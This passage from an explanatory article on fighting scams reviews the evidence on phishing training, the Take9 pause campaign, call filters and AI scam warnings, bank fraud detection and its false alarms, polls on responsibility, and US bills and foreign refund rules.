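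Most of that gap comes from lasting differences between people, such as how carefully they read email or how busy their jobs are. After adjusting for these, Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking and then seeing the advice made someone between 1.4 and 7.1 points more likely to click the next time. This doesn't prove that the advice did harm, because everyone who clicked was sent to a page, so the study can't show how often they would have clicked again without one.

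The increase seemed to depend on the type of page. It largely disappeared when the page focused on emotions and mental shortcuts or urged people to report suspicious emails, and it was slightly larger when the page showed the email with its warning signs marked. People who engaged with the advice were also more likely to click again than those who dismissed it, perhaps because they had learned that clicking had no bad consequences. These comparisons are less certain because each campaign used a different email as well as a different page.

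*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* reports a better result from a year of continuous training. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), the success rate of simulated phishing fell from 8.5 percent in January to an average of 4.2 percent in the last quarter. The lowest rate, 2.8 percent, came in August, when many employees were on holiday. New employees also affect such figures. During periods of hiring, they made up less than 10 percent of the workforce but accounted for about 25 percent of successful attempts, so they were at least three times as likely to be fooled as their colleagues:

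(25 / 10) / (75 / 90) = 3

A company that hires fewer people later in the year could therefore see its rate fall even if the training does nothing.

Halving the rate would be worth a lot to a household, but less to a company. If a criminal emails 100 employees and each has a 4.2 percent chance of being fooled, the chance that at least one is fooled is still about 99 percent:

1 − 0.958¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

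### Pausing for nine seconds

Craig Newmark's Take9 campaign, run with Aspen Digital, asks people to pause for nine seconds before they click, download or share anything. MediaPost's *'Sesame Street''s The Count Takes On Online Fraud, Scams* describes its latest videos, in which the Count urges viewers to count first. The campaign's creators argue that the pause gives people time to notice signs of a scam, such as a misspelled web address.

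Security researchers Bruce Schneier and Arun Vishwanath doubt that Take9, a campaign that asks people to pause for nine seconds before clicking, will help much. In Schneier on Security's *Why Take9 Won’t Improve Cybersecurity* (2025), they argue that people who don't know what to look for will be no wiser after the pause. The advice is also hard to follow all day, since someone who clicks on 200 links would spend half an hour waiting. Schneier and Vishwanath prefer specific warnings, such as a note that the recipient has never had an email from this sender. They also object that the campaign implicitly blames victims for failing to pause.

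Petelka and colleagues tested pauses in an experiment with 1,320 people, who checked whether the links in 15 emails worked. Three of the emails were phishing, which the instructions didn't mention. Most groups saw a warning with the link's true address when they moved the mouse over a suspicious link. For some, the link then stopped working for two to five seconds. Others could continue only by clicking the address in the warning, which made them look at it.

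Both methods reduced clicks on phishing links. Directing people's attention to the address worked better than the delay, and combining the two worked best. These results support Schneier and Vishwanath's view that people need to know what to look at, but suggest that a pause can help once they do. They don't test Take9 directly, because software imposed the delays and people didn't have to remember to count.

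The warnings also appeared on one genuine email per participant, and the restrictions reduced clicks on those emails too. Some of the benefit therefore came from people avoiding anything with a warning, whether or not it was dangerous. Fifty-nine percent of participants said they had clicked on links because they felt safe in a research study, so the differences between groups are more informative than the click rates themselves.

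Aspen Digital's *Take9* (2026) presents the polling behind the campaign. A quarter of people took no action to stay safe online, and only 22 percent strongly agreed that they knew which tools would help them avoid scams. This is a reasonable case for giving people simple advice, but it doesn't show that pausing for nine seconds reduces losses.

### Filters and AI detection

Filtering protects people without requiring them to notice anything. Since 2021, large US phone companies have had to add digital signatures to calls on their internet-based networks so that the receiving company can check whether the number is genuine. The companies also look at calling patterns, so a number that makes 5,000 very short calls in an hour is easy to block. A scammer who makes 30 calls a day from a number he has registered is much harder to catch, because the signature doesn't show whether the caller is honest.

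More than half of adults told AP-NORC that they still receive suspected scam attempts every day. That figure doesn't measure how well filters work, because people don't see most of what filters stop.

AI can also look for scams during a call. Some Google Pixel phones can analyse a conversation on the device and warn the owner if it follows a pattern common in scams, such as a supposed bank employee asking them to transfer money to a "safe" account.

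Even a correct warning may not be enough. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) compared 30 people who received a single warning during a simulated scam call with 30 who received none. The warned group was only slightly more suspicious, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. With groups this small, the experiment was likely to detect only a large effect, so a single warning may help a little. But a scammer who is still on the line can explain the warning away, for instance by saying that the bank's new security system often makes mistakes.

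Banks have information that neither the victim nor the phone company can see. The sender's bank can notice that a customer who rarely spends more than $200 is transferring $9,000 to a new recipient. The receiving bank may have even better evidence. If a student's account suddenly receives five large transfers from strangers and sends the money on within minutes, the student is probably moving money for criminals.

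The difficulty is that genuine payments vastly outnumber scams. Suppose a bank handles a million transfers a day, of which 500 are scams. Its system catches 80 percent of the scams and wrongly flags only 0.5 percent of the genuine transfers. That gives 400 correct alerts and about 5,000 false ones, so the share of alerts that are correct is

400 / (400 + 5,000) ≈ 7%

These numbers are invented, but they show why a detection rate means little without a false alarm rate. If 93 of every 100 warnings are about genuine payments, customers will soon ignore the warnings. The bank could warn customers only about the most suspicious transfers, but it would then miss more scams.

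### Who people think is responsible

Poll results seem to differ on who should stop scams. When Consumer Reports asked who has the primary responsibility, 29 percent of adults chose the owners of social media, messaging and sales platforms. Financial companies came fourth, at 14 percent. In an AP-NORC poll a few weeks earlier, banks and credit card companies came first, with 65 percent of adults saying these companies had a great deal or quite a lot of responsibility to block online scams.

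| Poll | What respondents did | Individuals | Platforms or tech companies | Government | Banks and financial companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Reports | Chose who is primarily responsible | 16% | 29% | 18% | 14% |
| AP-NORC | Rated each party separately | 57% | 58% | 54% | 65% |
| Take9 | Chose between "me" and government or law enforcement | 83% | – | 17% | – |
| Take9 | Chose between "me" and tech companies | 76% | 24% | – | – |

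Both results can be right. Suppose ten people all think banks have a lot of responsibility, but six think platforms have more and four think the government does. Banks would get 100 percent if people rated each party and zero if they could choose only one. In AP-NORC's poll, the four percentages add up to 234, so on average people gave a high rating to more than two of the four parties.

Consumer Reports also included messaging and shopping platforms in its question, while AP-NORC asked only about social media companies, which may have reduced support for platforms.

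Given the sample sizes, the small differences in the table could be due to chance. These include the 2-point gaps between government, consumers and financial companies in Consumer Reports' survey, and the gaps between platforms, individuals and government in AP-NORC's poll.

The Take9 results look even more different, with large majorities choosing "me". But the poll question was about who keeps people safe online, which is broader than who should stop scams. Someone can think it is up to them to lock their door and still expect the police to catch burglars. The question also allowed only two answers, so nobody could say the responsibility was shared. In a U.S. News survey, 39 percent said individuals should be the first line of defence, according to WTOP's *Survey* (2026).

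Older people expect more from institutions. In AP-NORC's poll, 77 percent of adults aged 60 and over said banks and credit card companies have a high level of responsibility, compared with 55 percent of those under 30. The age gaps were smaller for social media companies and the federal government. About 80 percent of Americans told Gallup that the government isn't doing enough to protect consumers from scams, according to ConsumerAffairs.

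The polls don't show who people think should pay for losses, because none of these questions separates blocking scams from refunding victims. A person may think platforms should do the most to block scams but that banks should refund the victims.

### Checking advertisers

Several proposals in Congress would give companies more responsibility. Winters, who supports them, set out the main ones in his July 2026 testimony.

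| Bill | What it would do | Stage by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SCAM Act | Make platforms do more to stop scam advertisements | Introduced in the Senate in February 2026 |
| STOP Act | Let banks briefly hold suspicious payments | Passed a House committee 51–0 |
| Reportscams.gov Act | Create a central place to report scams | Introduced in the Senate |
| Tax Relief for Fraud Victims Act | Stop taxing victims on money they lost | Introduced in the House |

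Any of these that don't become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to start again.

The SCAM Act and similar state proposals would make platforms take more responsibility for the advertisements they sell, for example by checking who the advertisers are. A scammer would then have to prove his identity before advertising a fake investment, which would also give the police his name. New York legislators have proposed a state law on fraudulent social media advertising.

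These checks don't have to stop every scammer to be worthwhile. Many scams make money only because advertising is cheap, and having to obtain a new stolen identity after every ban would raise scammers' costs. Platforms can fairly object that the checks are expensive and would delay honest small businesses, and that criminals would still get through with stolen documents or by taking over a genuine advertiser's account. But platforms also earn money from scam advertisements until they remove them, so they have less reason to act on their own than a bank that has to refund its customers.

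Checking advertisers would do nothing about scams that begin with an email, phone call or direct message, as most attempts do. Attempts on social media may succeed more often, though.

### Holding payments or refunding them

The STOP Act deals with the transfer of money. If the grandfather sent $9,000 by bank transfer instead of giving cash to a courier, a hold until the next day would give him time to reach his granddaughter and the receiving bank time to look into the account. But at the false alarm rate in the earlier example, a bank that held every flagged transfer would delay about 12 genuine payments for each scam it caught. Some of those would be deposits on flats or wages that people need that day. Winters therefore wants banks to decide by the end of the next business day.

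A hold prevents a loss, while a reimbursement rule determines who bears it. In the United States, that is usually the victim if they sent the money themselves. Other countries have taken different approaches:

- **The United Kingdom** has required banks to refund most victims of this kind of fraud since October 2024, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. They can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable, and can deduct up to £100.
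- **Singapore** introduced shared duties for banks and phone companies in December 2024. If a phishing victim loses money through an unauthorised transaction, the bank pays if it failed in its duties. If it didn't, the phone company pays if it failed in its own. Otherwise, the victim bears the loss. Payments that victims authorise are not covered.
- **Australia** passed a law in February 2025 that allows the government to impose duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and respond to scams. Companies that fail in these duties can face large fines and may have to compensate victims. The law left many of the details to later rules for each industry.

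The grandfather's $9,000 transfer would probably qualify for a refund under the British rules but not under Singapore's. In Australia, the outcome would depend on whether a company had failed in one of its duties.

Banks often object that guaranteed refunds make customers less careful and encourage false claims. The British exceptions are meant to limit both problems. Even customers who expect a refund have reason to be careful, because a scam can cause hardship while they wait for the money. A person who believes his granddaughter is in jail isn't thinking about whether his bank will repay him. The objection is stronger for risky investments, where a customer might ignore a warning because he expects the bank to cover any loss.

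Refunds also change what banks gain from prevention. In the earlier example, a flagged transfer had about a 7 percent chance of being a scam. If the average scam transfer is $5,000, the expected loss is

0.07 × $5,000 = $350

A bank has more reason to spend $20 on calling the customer if it has to cover that loss. Splitting the loss between the sending and receiving banks, as the UK does, also gives the receiving bank a reason to close accounts that criminals use.

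Banks have a fairer complaint about paying for scams that start on someone else's platform. If banks cover every loss, a social media company has no financial reason to reject scam advertisements. Australia deals with this better by placing duties on all the companies involved, but this can make it harder for victims to get their money back, because they may have to show which company failed, and each company can blame the others. One solution is for the bank to refund the victim first and then recover part of the money from the platform.

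The British rules on bank reimbursement don't cover cryptocurrency transfers, or money that victims move to their own account at an exchange before sending it to a scammer. These exclusions would matter a great deal in the United States, where more than half of reported losses involve cryptocurrency.

### Faster reporting and less data for sale

Quick reporting can save money even if the rules on who is liable stay the same. An FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen funds can stop about half of the money when cases reach it quickly enough, according to Winters. But only 642 of more than 201,000 complaints from older people in 2025, or about 0.3 percent, entered this process. Sending the team every complaint wouldn't save half of all losses, because many victims pay in cryptocurrency or realise what happened only weeks later. Still, a single reporting site that automatically passed urgent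 cases to the team could help many more than 642 people.

Winters also wants limits on the sale of personal data, which would make personalised scams harder to prepare. The marketing company Epsilon sold lists of vulnerable older Americans to scammers, and in 2021 it agreed to pay victims $127.5 million. Limits would probably help gradually, because criminals would keep the data they already have.
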